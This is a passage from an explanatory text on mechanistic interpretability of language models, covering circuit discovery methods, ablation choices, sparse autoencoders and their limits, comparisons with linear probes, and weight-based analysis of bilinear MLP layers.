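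ACDC needs at least one run per connection. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) reduces this to two forward passes and one backward pass with edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP applies the gradient estimate from attribution patching to every connection, ranks the connections by the absolute size of the estimate and keeps the top k. It recovered the known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks.

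That is odd, because EAP approximates the effects that ACDC measures exactly, and the approximation is poor. In the small model where Syed and colleagues checked it, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects. One explanation is that the benchmark rewards overlap with circuits found by people, and those circuits are imperfect. Overlap is also a poor predictor of whether a circuit works. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the Mary and John circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. On subject-verb agreement, an EAP circuit overlapped heavily with one found by real patching but still failed, probably because it lacked a crucial connection from the input to the first MLP layer.

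A variant called EAP-IG tries to correct the estimate with integrated gradients. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes it as averaging the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean values, instead of using only the gradient at one end. This helps when the curve is flat at that end. In the earlier example of saturated attention, the score fell from 6 to −2 and the head's weight fell by 0.88, but the slope at 6 predicted a drop of only 0.02. Averaging the slopes at 5, 3, 1 and −1 gives 0.111, which predicts a drop of 8 × 0.111 ≈ 0.89.

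Better estimates for single connections still don't guarantee a working circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared ACDC and EAP-IG on a copying task in Pythia models. In the four models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, ACDC circuits reached 88–96% accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size reached 2–15%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many connections as ACDC to recover half of the model's accuracy. Because it scores each connection independently, it can keep connections that don't link up with each other. This ranking may not hold generally, since a version of EAP-IG did best on average in a benchmark the paper cites. ACDC also took a lot of compute, about 736 GPU-hours for 75 circuits, or roughly ten hours each, even though the models are tiny by current standards.

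*MechRL* (2026) replaces the fixed pruning rule with a policy trained by reinforcement learning on twelve behaviours of GPT-2 small. The policy also found a circuit for a behaviour outside its training set. Most of these methods need a suitable corrupted prompt for every clean one. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that such pairs are much harder to write for natural text or multi-step behaviour than for fixed templates.

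### How the ablation changes the score

A circuit's faithfulness also depends on what researchers do to the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed, for instance, in whether they removed components or connections, and whether they replaced values with averages or values from another prompt.

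Miller and colleagues then rescored the Mary and John circuit. Scores were lower when they replaced values with those from a single other prompt instead of averages, and when they ablated at every token position instead of only the positions that the circuit leaves out. Removing connections gave substantially higher scores than removing components. Across the variants, some scores were above 100% and others below 0%. The procedure that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which removes connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model did.

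The circuit matches the model on average, but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A percentage of this kind becomes very large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

The circuit an ablation finds can depend on which value replaces the original. Miller and colleagues compared ablations on tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs. One program calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". It uses a connection that carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with one from another prompt changes nothing, so the connection looks unnecessary. Setting it to zero removes the positions and breaks the program. Both results are correct, because the first ablation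 tests whether the connection carries information that varies between prompts, and the second tests whether the program needs the connection. Similarly, zero ablation on the store prompt tests for the components that make the model output a name at all, while using average values keeps those components working and tests only the choice between names.

A circuit's size also depends on the required faithfulness score, so *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports sizes at several targets. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses formal verification to handle the choice of replacement values. It requires a circuit to stay within a set tolerance for every value that the missing parts could take over a continuous range of inputs. The result then doesn't depend on a few sampled values, although someone still has to choose the range.

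### How circuits vary with the inputs

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether finding different circuits for two sets of prompts means that the model handles them differently. They used a task whose rule never changes. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, and the model has to produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the training data, plus a mixed control set. They ran ACDC on three independent samples for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave the 75 circuits.

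The circuits differed slightly more between word-frequency bands than within them. The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.366 for circuits from different bands and 0.385 for circuits from different samples of the same band, so most of the variation had nothing to do with word frequency. The gap between the two figures was statistically reliable and ranged from 0.013 to 0.032 across the five models.

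The connections found for only one band were not specialised for it either. Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the connections shared by all five conditions and measured the gain in accuracy. On other bands, the gain was 81–97% as large as on the band where ACDC had found them. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the connections shared by all five and the full circuits. The researchers call the pattern "phantom specialization".

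However, the full circuits were not always interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the more common words, but circuits from the common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the other circuits' connections. That is compatible with a single mechanism, but a circuit extracted from common words can leave out connections that matter for rare ones.

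To check that the method could detect specialisation, the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall from the table on MLP layers. This time the method found a difference. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

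The study's main recommendation is to compare circuits by their connections rather than their components. Many evaluations keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit, which lets information flow along routes that the search had deleted. In the largest Pythia model, the core shared by all five conditions was about 12% accurate when the researchers kept only its own connections. Accuracy rose by 85 percentage points when they kept all of its components' outgoing connections, so an incomplete circuit can look almost perfect under this kind of evaluation.

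Miller and colleagues found the opposite for the Mary and John circuit, which scored higher when they tested it at the level of connections. Both results can be right, because keeping fewer connections usually hurts accuracy but can raise the logit difference if some of the deleted connections favour the wrong name. The level of evaluation therefore has to match the claim, so if a circuit is described as a set of connections, the test must keep only those connections.

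Bayat Makou and colleagues also advise testing each circuit on the other conditions' inputs, running the search at least three times, and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. Their evidence comes from one model family and mainly from one artificial task, although a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. ACDC also kept or removed each connection at all token positions at once, so the researchers could not detect bands that use the same connection at different positions.

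The opposite mistake is also possible, because two prompts can share a circuit while different signals pass through it. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and others in which the same name mover head kept its role across sentence templates but carried different internal signals. A circuit made of heads and connections cannot show this difference, because it specifies which head reads another's output but not what that output contains.

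## Sparse autoencoders: splitting activations into features

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to find out what a head's output or any other internal state contains. They train this small neural network to rewrite the state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. The J-space search did something similar with lens vectors, but it used one vector for each vocabulary token. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from the model's states, so they can represent things that have no single-token name.

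### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder computes a strength for every direction in the dictionary, and the decoder adds the directions up in those proportions. For a state x:

f(i) = ReLU(e(i) · x + b(i))

x̂ = c + Σ over i of f(i) · d(i)

The vector e(i) detects feature i, and the decoder writes the direction d(i) for it. The constants b(i) and c are also learned, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the state has coordinates, because superposition would allow the model to store that many features.

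To train the autoencoder, researchers run the model on a large amount of text, save the states at one layer and minimise

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · Σ over i of f(i)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, called an L1 penalty, which discourages using many features at once. Without it, a dictionary this large could reproduce every state in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) also multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction. Otherwise, training could halve all the strengths and double the lengths of all the directions, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

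Researchers usually call the learned directions features, although training doesn't guarantee that each one stands for a single concept. Some prefer the neutral term latents.

A small example has three features in a plane, represented by arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other. The dot product of any two is −0.5. All the constants are zero, and the encoder uses the same arrows as the decoder, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023).

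| State | Dot products with the three arrows | After ReLU | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the first feature | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | Exact |
| First feature plus second feature | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Right direction, half the length |

In the first case the interference is negative, so ReLU removes it. In the second, each feature lowers the other's reading from 1 to 0.5. A different encoder would not get every case right either. To read the first feature correctly both alone and next to either of the others, its encoder vector would need dot products of 1, 0 and 0 with the three arrows. This is impossible because the arrows sum to zero, so the dot products must also sum to zero.

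As with superposition itself, the problem is smaller when there are many dimensions and few features are active at once.

### TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty makes active features look weaker than they are. Suppose a state consists of one feature at strength 2, and λ is 0.4. The autoencoder then chooses the activation f that minimises (2 − f)² + 0.4f, which is 1.8. For a feature at strength 0.1, the best f is 0, so the feature disappears.

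Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. To check this, they fixed which features were active on each state and searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU autoencoders the best strengths were higher on average than the encoder's, but in TopK autoencoders they were not. TopK gives every token exactly k features, whether it is a comma or a word with several meanings, which Gao and colleagues think is probably not ideal.

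JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary. It sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. In the pentagon of five features described earlier, a feature at strength 1 causes a false reading of 0.31 on its neighbours. Adding a constant of −0.4 before an ordinary ReLU removes the false reading but also lowers the true one to 0.6. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.4 removes the 0.31 and keeps the 1. Because the function jumps at the threshold, the threshold has no usable gradient, and training has to approximate one.

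Large dictionaries also tend to have many dead features, which never activate. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features died in some experiments. They reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder by starting the encoder with the same directions as the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss.

### Labelling a feature and testing the label

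Training produces numbered directions without labels for what each one represents. To interpret them, Cunningham and colleagues used an automated procedure from OpenAI. GPT-4 was given five text fragments on which a feature was strongly active, with its strength at each token, and wrote a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's strength on ten other fragments, five strongly activating and five random. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object") and 0.57 (the number 5, with weaker activity on names).

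A description can score well and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the description "stop" got a high score. Descriptions based only on the strongest examples can also mislead, since many neurons seem to have a single meaning until one checks their weaker activations. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) therefore sampled examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The descriptions still fit less well at low strengths.

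The better test is to change the feature and see what the model does. The autoencoder learns only from the states at one layer and never sees what later layers do with them. If the effect on the output matches a label based on the input, that match can't be a product of the training. The usual intervention is steering along the feature's direction:

h′ = h + α · d(i)

To give a feature a particular value, one sets α to that value minus the feature's current strength. This leaves the autoencoder's reconstruction error in the state.

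In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues tested a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to respond to errors in code. It fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same typo in English prose. It also fired on division by zero. When the researchers set the feature to three times its maximum activation on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they set it to minus five times its maximum on code with the typo, the model gave the output of the correct code. When they also added another prompt marker at the end, the model rewrote the function without the typo, though this last result depended on the details of the prompt.

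These results are striking, but the interventions push the feature far outside its normal range, so they raise the same doubt as patches that put a model into an abnormal state. Setting an active feature to zero is a milder test. On the prompt 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', zeroing either a feature for wanting to be alone or one for sadness reduced the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" more than zeroing any other feature.

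### From 70 million parameters to production models

The first studies used very small models. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and one training run took less than an hour on a single GPU. Their features got higher automated scores than the stream's own coordinates, random directions, or directions found by principal component analysis or independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last one.

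They also used activation patching on the indirect object task in Pythia-410M, copying only the strengths of selected features from a sentence with a different answer. To reach a given KL divergence from the other sentence's output, they had to patch fewer features than principal components, and the feature patches changed the state less.

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion saved activations, and mostly analysed one with 4,096. A colleague rated features and neurons without knowing which was which, on a scale where anything above 8 meant fairly interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he couldn't guess what the neuron stood for. In another test, a language model used the label of each feature or neuron to judge whether it makes a given token more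 likely. The model was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing gives 50%.

The following year, two groups applied the method to commercial models. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues set that feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

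| Study | Where | Dictionary size | How good is the reconstruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M, layer 2 | A few thousand at most | Raises perplexity from 25 to 40 |
| Bricken and colleagues | The MLP layer of a one-layer model | 4,096 | Keeps 79% of the layer's benefit to the loss |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, five-sixths of the way up | 16 million | Gives the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute |
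| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 1 to 34 million | Explains at least 65% of the variance |

Most of the features found in Claude did not closely match any single neuron. For 82% of those checked in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Randomly chosen features were also easier to explain than randomly chosen neurons, but the size of this advantage in other models is less clear. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares public autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 with the models' own MLP layers, and finds only a small gap in interpretability.

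Most researchers now use public suites of trained autoencoders, because training a dictionary for every layer is expensive. *Gemma Scope* (2024) covered the layers and sublayers of Gemma 2 with JumpReLU autoencoders. The suite has over 400 autoencoders with more than 30 million features, according to VentureBeat's *DeepMind's Gemma Scope peers under the hood of large language models*. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extends this to every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its tools have over a trillion parameters in total, far more than the models themselves, and producing them involved storing about 110 petabytes of data.

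The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides TopK autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen models, with k set to 50 or 100. The team used them as development tools. When a model switched to Chinese in the middle of an English answer, they ranked the active features, found one for Chinese text and suppressed it, which removed the Chinese. They also penalised such features during fine-tuning to reduce language mixing. Finally, they amplified repetition features to generate examples of endless repetition, which would otherwise be rare, and used these to train a model not to repeat itself.

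### What the reconstruction leaves out

None of the dictionaries reproduces a layer exactly, and how large the error appears depends heavily on the measure. Researchers often compare the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2% on that measure, but zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. A more informative result is that when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. This means the reconstruction lost or distorted much of what GPT-4 uses at that layer.

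Sparse autoencoders seem to miss some kinds of structure systematically. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Engels and others in which a linear function of the original state could predict much of the reconstruction error's size and direction. One workaround is to keep the error as an extra term next to the features. This makes the sum exact, but every explanation then includes a vector that hasn't been interpreted.

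Some of the missing content is rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the text. They estimate that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features. A combination of other features can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own, as when "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

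A larger dictionary reduces reconstruction error, but this is an improvement only up to a point. With enough features, an autoencoder could reconstruct every state perfectly by giving each one its own direction, which would not explain any of them.

### Splitting, absorption and nested dictionaries

As dictionaries grow, features also split into narrower ones. Claude's smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one two, and the largest eleven. In the one-layer model, a single feature for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) became three when the dictionary grew from 512 to 4,096 features. One fired on letters and another on digits. The third responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a pattern Bricken and colleagues didn't recognize at first.

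They see little harm in this because they think the model has clusters of similar features, and a small dictionary gives a coarse summary of each cluster. The base64 example supports this view, since the finer features picked out a real distinction that nobody had thought to look for.

Absorption is harder to defend. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that begin with "e" and another for "elephant". The word "elephant" should activate both, but the autoencoder can add the "begins with e" direction to the "elephant" direction and leave the general feature off. The reconstruction is just as good and the code is sparser, so training favors this solution. The general feature then fires on words that begin with "e" except "elephant", and someone who uses it as a detector will miss that word without warning.

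Nested dictionaries, called Matryoshka autoencoders after the Russian dolls, try to prevent this. Training requires the first, say, 1,000 features to reconstruct the state by themselves, then the first 4,000, and so on up to the full dictionary:

loss = Σ over nested sizes m of |x − x̂(m)|² + sparsity penalty

Here x̂(m) uses only the first m features. If the general "begins with e" feature is in the first group and "elephant" is in a later one, the first group has to represent "elephant" without the specific feature. Switching the general feature off would then increase the error. Google DeepMind used this technique for Gemma Scope 2 and says it finds more useful concepts and fixes some flaws of the first Gemma Scope. The technique still requires choosing the sizes, and it reconstructs activations somewhat less well because the early features have to work for several reconstructions at once.

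### Is there one right dictionary?

Cunningham and colleagues found an early hint that better training would not fix these problems or recover the model's true features. As they varied the penalty, error and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no kink to suggest that one level of sparsity was the right one.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some replaced existing features, but others improved the reconstruction by adding information that the smaller dictionary lacked. They then trained a second autoencoder on the larger dictionary's directions to see whether those could be split further. It split a feature for Einstein into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people. If small dictionaries are incomplete and the features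 of large ones can be split further, no dictionary size gives a complete list of basic units.

This argument is strong against a unique dictionary but weaker against dictionaries in general. Although "Einstein" has parts, the model might well use it as a unit instead of handling the parts separately, and only experiments on later layers could show which it does.

The features also depend on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that about 30% of the features were shared. TopK autoencoders varied more between seeds than ReLU ones with an L1 penalty, so a change that improves reconstruction may make the features less reproducible.

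Bricken and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result. They compared dictionaries from two separately trained one-layer transformers and found that the typical feature's activations had a correlation of 0.72 with those of its best match in the other dictionary, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The two results are compatible, because features can correlate at 0.72 without being the same, and a one-layer model with 512 neurons has far less for dictionaries to split up differently. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the space but shouldn't be taken for a complete list of the features the model uses.

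The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its training text. Sharkey and colleagues describe work by Kissane and others in which autoencoders trained on ordinary web text generally had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chats did. A search for a dangerous concept may therefore find nothing only because the autoencoder wasn't trained on suitable text.

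### Comparison with linear probes

If we only want to know whether a particular concept is present in a state, we can collect labelled examples and fit a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the state's coordinates and compares it with a threshold. This takes little compute and needs no dictionary.

Gao and colleagues found that the best single feature predicted the labels of 61 classification tasks better than the best single coordinate of the residual stream. A single coordinate is a weak baseline, because the stream's coordinates are arbitrary and a probe can use all of them.

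In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared probes on autoencoder features with ordinary methods on 113 datasets. They focused on conditions where autoencoders ought to help, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. The autoencoder probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. In an earlier result, one feature had distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences more accurately than a standard dataset's official labels, so it could be used to find mistakes in those labels. The researchers found that simpler methods could also detect problems in datasets.

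Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar trouble in March 2025. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including jailbreak attempts unlike those in the training data. Linear probes did this almost perfectly. Probes restricted to a few autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar messages, and training the autoencoders on chat data closed only part of the gap. The team said it would give this line of research lower priority, although Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

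The best reply is that these tests all start from a concept someone already has in mind. A probe can't find what nobody has thought to label, and *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are for discovering such unknowns. The base64 feature for encoded text is one example, and the Qwen team's search for whatever feature was active when the language changed is another. The reply seems right to us, but it narrows the claim for sparse autoencoders to discovery. For monitoring a known risk, a simple probe should be the default, and a sparse autoencoder is worth the effort only if it beats the probe.

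### Features in networks that have learned nothing

An autoencoder might also find patterns that come from the text rather than from the model. Bricken and colleagues checked this by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer transformer, which destroys what it has learned. Many of the resulting features were for single tokens, such as "span" or "file". The others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, and the researchers couldn't make sense of them. They concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure.

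Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) got a more worrying result in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* when they trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. The automated labelling scores were similar to those for the trained models. Even a random network produces different activations for different tokens, so a sparse code can recover the tokens, and a simple description like "fires on the word 'file'" easily scores well.

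The two studies agree about what a random network contains but disagree about how easy it is to notice. A person reading the features sees that they are shallow, while the standard score measures only how predictable they are. An average labelling score is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has captured what a model learned. This problem doesn't affect the steering results in the same way, because a random network has learned nothing about bugs in code, so no direction in it could make it write a plausible error message.

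### What a list of features cannot show

Even a perfect dictionary would describe only the activations passed between a model's computations. Sharkey and colleagues stress that the weights carry out those computations, and the autoencoder doesn't take them as input. It also treats each activation as a sum of separate features, so it doesn't explain why some features form shapes, such as the circle formed by the months of the year. PolySAE lets features interact in the decoder, while transcoders approximate how an MLP layer transforms its input.

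Another feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on the names of functions that add numbers. If a function called "bar" only calls another function, the feature fires on "bar" when the other function adds but not when it multiplies. Turning the feature up on code that multiplies 1 by 2 made the model answer 3. So the direction stands for addition, and the model's answer can depend on it. But the dictionary doesn't show how earlier layers connected the two functions, or how later layers used the feature to produce 3.

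## Tensor decompositions: reading structure from the weights

A sparse autoencoder lists features without showing how the model computes them. The weights determine this computation, so a few researchers have tried to read it directly from the weights with tensor decompositions. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl et al., 2026) surveys the uses of tensors from tokenization to deployment and ranks interpretability as the least developed stage after tokenization. It discusses only three substantive works on interpretability, which introduced bilinear MLPs, PolySAE and TensorLens.

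### Three ways to split a tensor

The order of a tensor is the number of indices it takes to pick out one entry. A vector has order one and a matrix has order two. A shop's sales records form a third-order tensor if they give a number for each combination of customer, product and month.

The CP (canonical polyadic) decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of rank-one pieces, each built from one vector per index:

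T(i, j, k) = Σ over r of a(r, i) · b(r, j) · c(r, k)

One piece of the sales tensor might combine a group of customers (parents), a group of products (school supplies) and a seasonal pattern (a peak in August).

The Tucker decomposition instead chooses a separate set of directions for each index. A small core tensor records how strongly each combination of directions occurs. With two customer groups, three product groups and four seasons, the core has 24 entries. The higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD) is a Tucker decomposition whose directions for each index are at right angles. It finds the directions for an index by flattening the tensor into a matrix with that index as its rows, then applying the ordinary singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size.

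For interpretability, the important difference between Tucker and CP decompositions is whether the pieces are unique. In a Tucker decomposition, we can rotate the directions and adjust the core to match without changing the tensor, so Tarasov and colleagues warn that the individual directions have no direct interpretation. The CP pieces are unique, apart from their order and scaling, if the vectors are varied enough. However, finding the smallest number of pieces is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. For a fixed number of pieces, a best approximation may not exist.

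### An MLP layer without its nonlinearity

Many current language models use a gated MLP layer, which multiplies two sets of numbers together:

gated MLP(x) = P [ (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx) ]

Here W, V and P are weight matrices, σ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study what happens without σ. Each neuron then computes the product of two weighted sums of the inputs:

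neuron(x) = (w · x)(v · x) = Σ over i, j of w(i) v(j) x(i) x(j)

where w and v are the neuron's rows of W and V. This is a quadratic form: a weighted sum of products of two inputs. The whole layer is therefore described exactly by a third-order tensor, with one index for the output and two for the inputs:

B(k, i, j) = Σ over neurons n of P(k, n) W(n, i) V(n, j)

This is already a CP decomposition, with one piece per neuron. For a layer with GPT-2 small's dimensions, the full tensor would have 768³ ≈ 453 million entries, but the three matrices represent it with about 7 million. Splitting the tensor by neuron is usually not the most informative choice, though.

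Suppose we want to know what makes the layer write in a certain output direction, such as the direction that raises the logit for "Mary". We weight each slice of the tensor by the matching component of that direction and add the slices to get a matrix Q. The layer's output along the direction is then xᵀQx. Since x(i)x(j) and x(j)x(i) are the same number, only the sum of Q(i, j) and Q(j, i) affects the output, so we can replace both entries with their average, which makes Q symmetric.

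A symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to each other. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor. With eigenvectors q(m) of length 1 and eigenvalues λ(m),

xᵀQx = Σ over m of λ(m) (q(m) · x)²

So the output is a sum of terms, one per eigenvector, with no interactions between them. For any number of terms, the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value give the best approximation to Q.

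The simplest example is a neuron that multiplies its two inputs, x1 · x2. After averaging, its matrix has 0 on the diagonal and 0.5 off the diagonal. Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 0.5 and −0.5 respectively. The corresponding terms are (x1 + x2)²/4 and −(x1 − x2)²/4.

| Input | Term from (1, 1) | Term from (1, −1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
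| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The two terms cancel if only one input is on, and only the positive term remains if both are on. The neuron is therefore an "and" gate for inputs of 0 or 1. A pair of eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign is typical of such a gate.

Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on small networks that classify images of handwritten digits. For each digit's output direction, the strongest eigenvectors looked like parts of that digit, such as the top stroke of a 5. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit preserved almost all of the accuracy. The top eigenvector was also stable, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between training runs, whereas sparse autoencoders are much less reproducible.

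Pearce and colleagues ran another test in which the right answer was known in advance. They trained a bilinear network to answer "true" if an image resembled one particular picture of a 1 or its negative. The trained network had one large positive eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector was the picture. The eigenvector's term squares its overlap with the image, so it is large for both the picture and its negative. Earlier researchers had reverse-engineered a conventional network trained on the same task, but they needed the training data and a hint about what to look for.

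The weights also provided enough information to design an attack. Patterns built from the eigenvectors for the digit 3 were added to images of other digits, which made the network more likely to classify those images as 3. These patterns lowered accuracy much more than scrambled versions of them did. This is causal evidence that the network uses the eigenvector directions, which were found without running it.

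### The "not good" circuit

The output directions to study are less obvious in a language model. Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with bilinear MLPs on simple children's stories, then trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of its MLP layers and used the learned features as directions. Multiplying a layer's tensor by these directions gives a weight for each combination of two input features and one output feature. This weight shows how strongly the pair contributes to the output feature when both inputs are active, information missing from a list of features.

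The paper's main example is a "not-good" output feature, which is active on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't" and raises the logits of positive words such as "good", "safe" and "nice". It is named for leading the model to write "good" after "not". This makes sense when a story is about to say something negative. If the milk has gone sour, "the milk was" is likely to be followed by "bad", and "the milk was not" by "good".

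The largest interactions match this description. Features that predict negative words interact strongly and positively with features for negation, while neither kind interacts much with itself. The output feature therefore needs both, as an "and" gate does. The matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, close to the equal and opposite pair in the example of x1 · x2. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their effects cancel. Adding a negation feature strongly activates the positive eigenvector.

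The two eigenvectors reproduce the feature only approximately. The activation computed from them has a correlation of 0.66 with the real one, which accounts for a little under half of the variance. The correlation rises to 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked the circuit, and their evidence for it is this match between activations rather than an ablation. Still, they describe a specific mechanism that anyone can check against the weights, whereas attribution patching would have estimated the same interaction from gradients on sample texts.

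The pattern seems to extend beyond one feature. Pearce and colleagues approximated each output feature using its top eigenvectors in three bilinear language models, the largest with 335 million parameters. On inputs where the feature was active, an approximation using one eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's actual activations. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. Correlations were generally lower on inputs where the feature was inactive, so the approximation predicts large activations better than it predicts when the feature should be off.

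These results depend heavily on how long the autoencoder was trained. Across five autoencoders trained on the same layer, each for twice as long as the one before, the average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The first and last autoencoders would have scored about the same on most measures of quality. The finding that features are simple functions of the layer's input therefore depends partly on the autoencoder being well trained, and a poor result might mean only that it needed more training.

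Using an autoencoder also makes the analysis depend on data again, which reading the weights was supposed to avoid. If no output directions are available, HOSVD can suggest some by flattening the tensor's two input indices into one. On the digit images, the most important direction it found separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal one (mainly 5). Pearce and colleagues did not find these directions more interpretable than the digits themselves. They also point out that an eigenvector is not guaranteed to have a single meaning. Eigenvectors must be at right angles to each other, but features in superposition overlap, so if an output depends on many features, its eigenvectors may mix them.

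### Comparing whole networks from their weights

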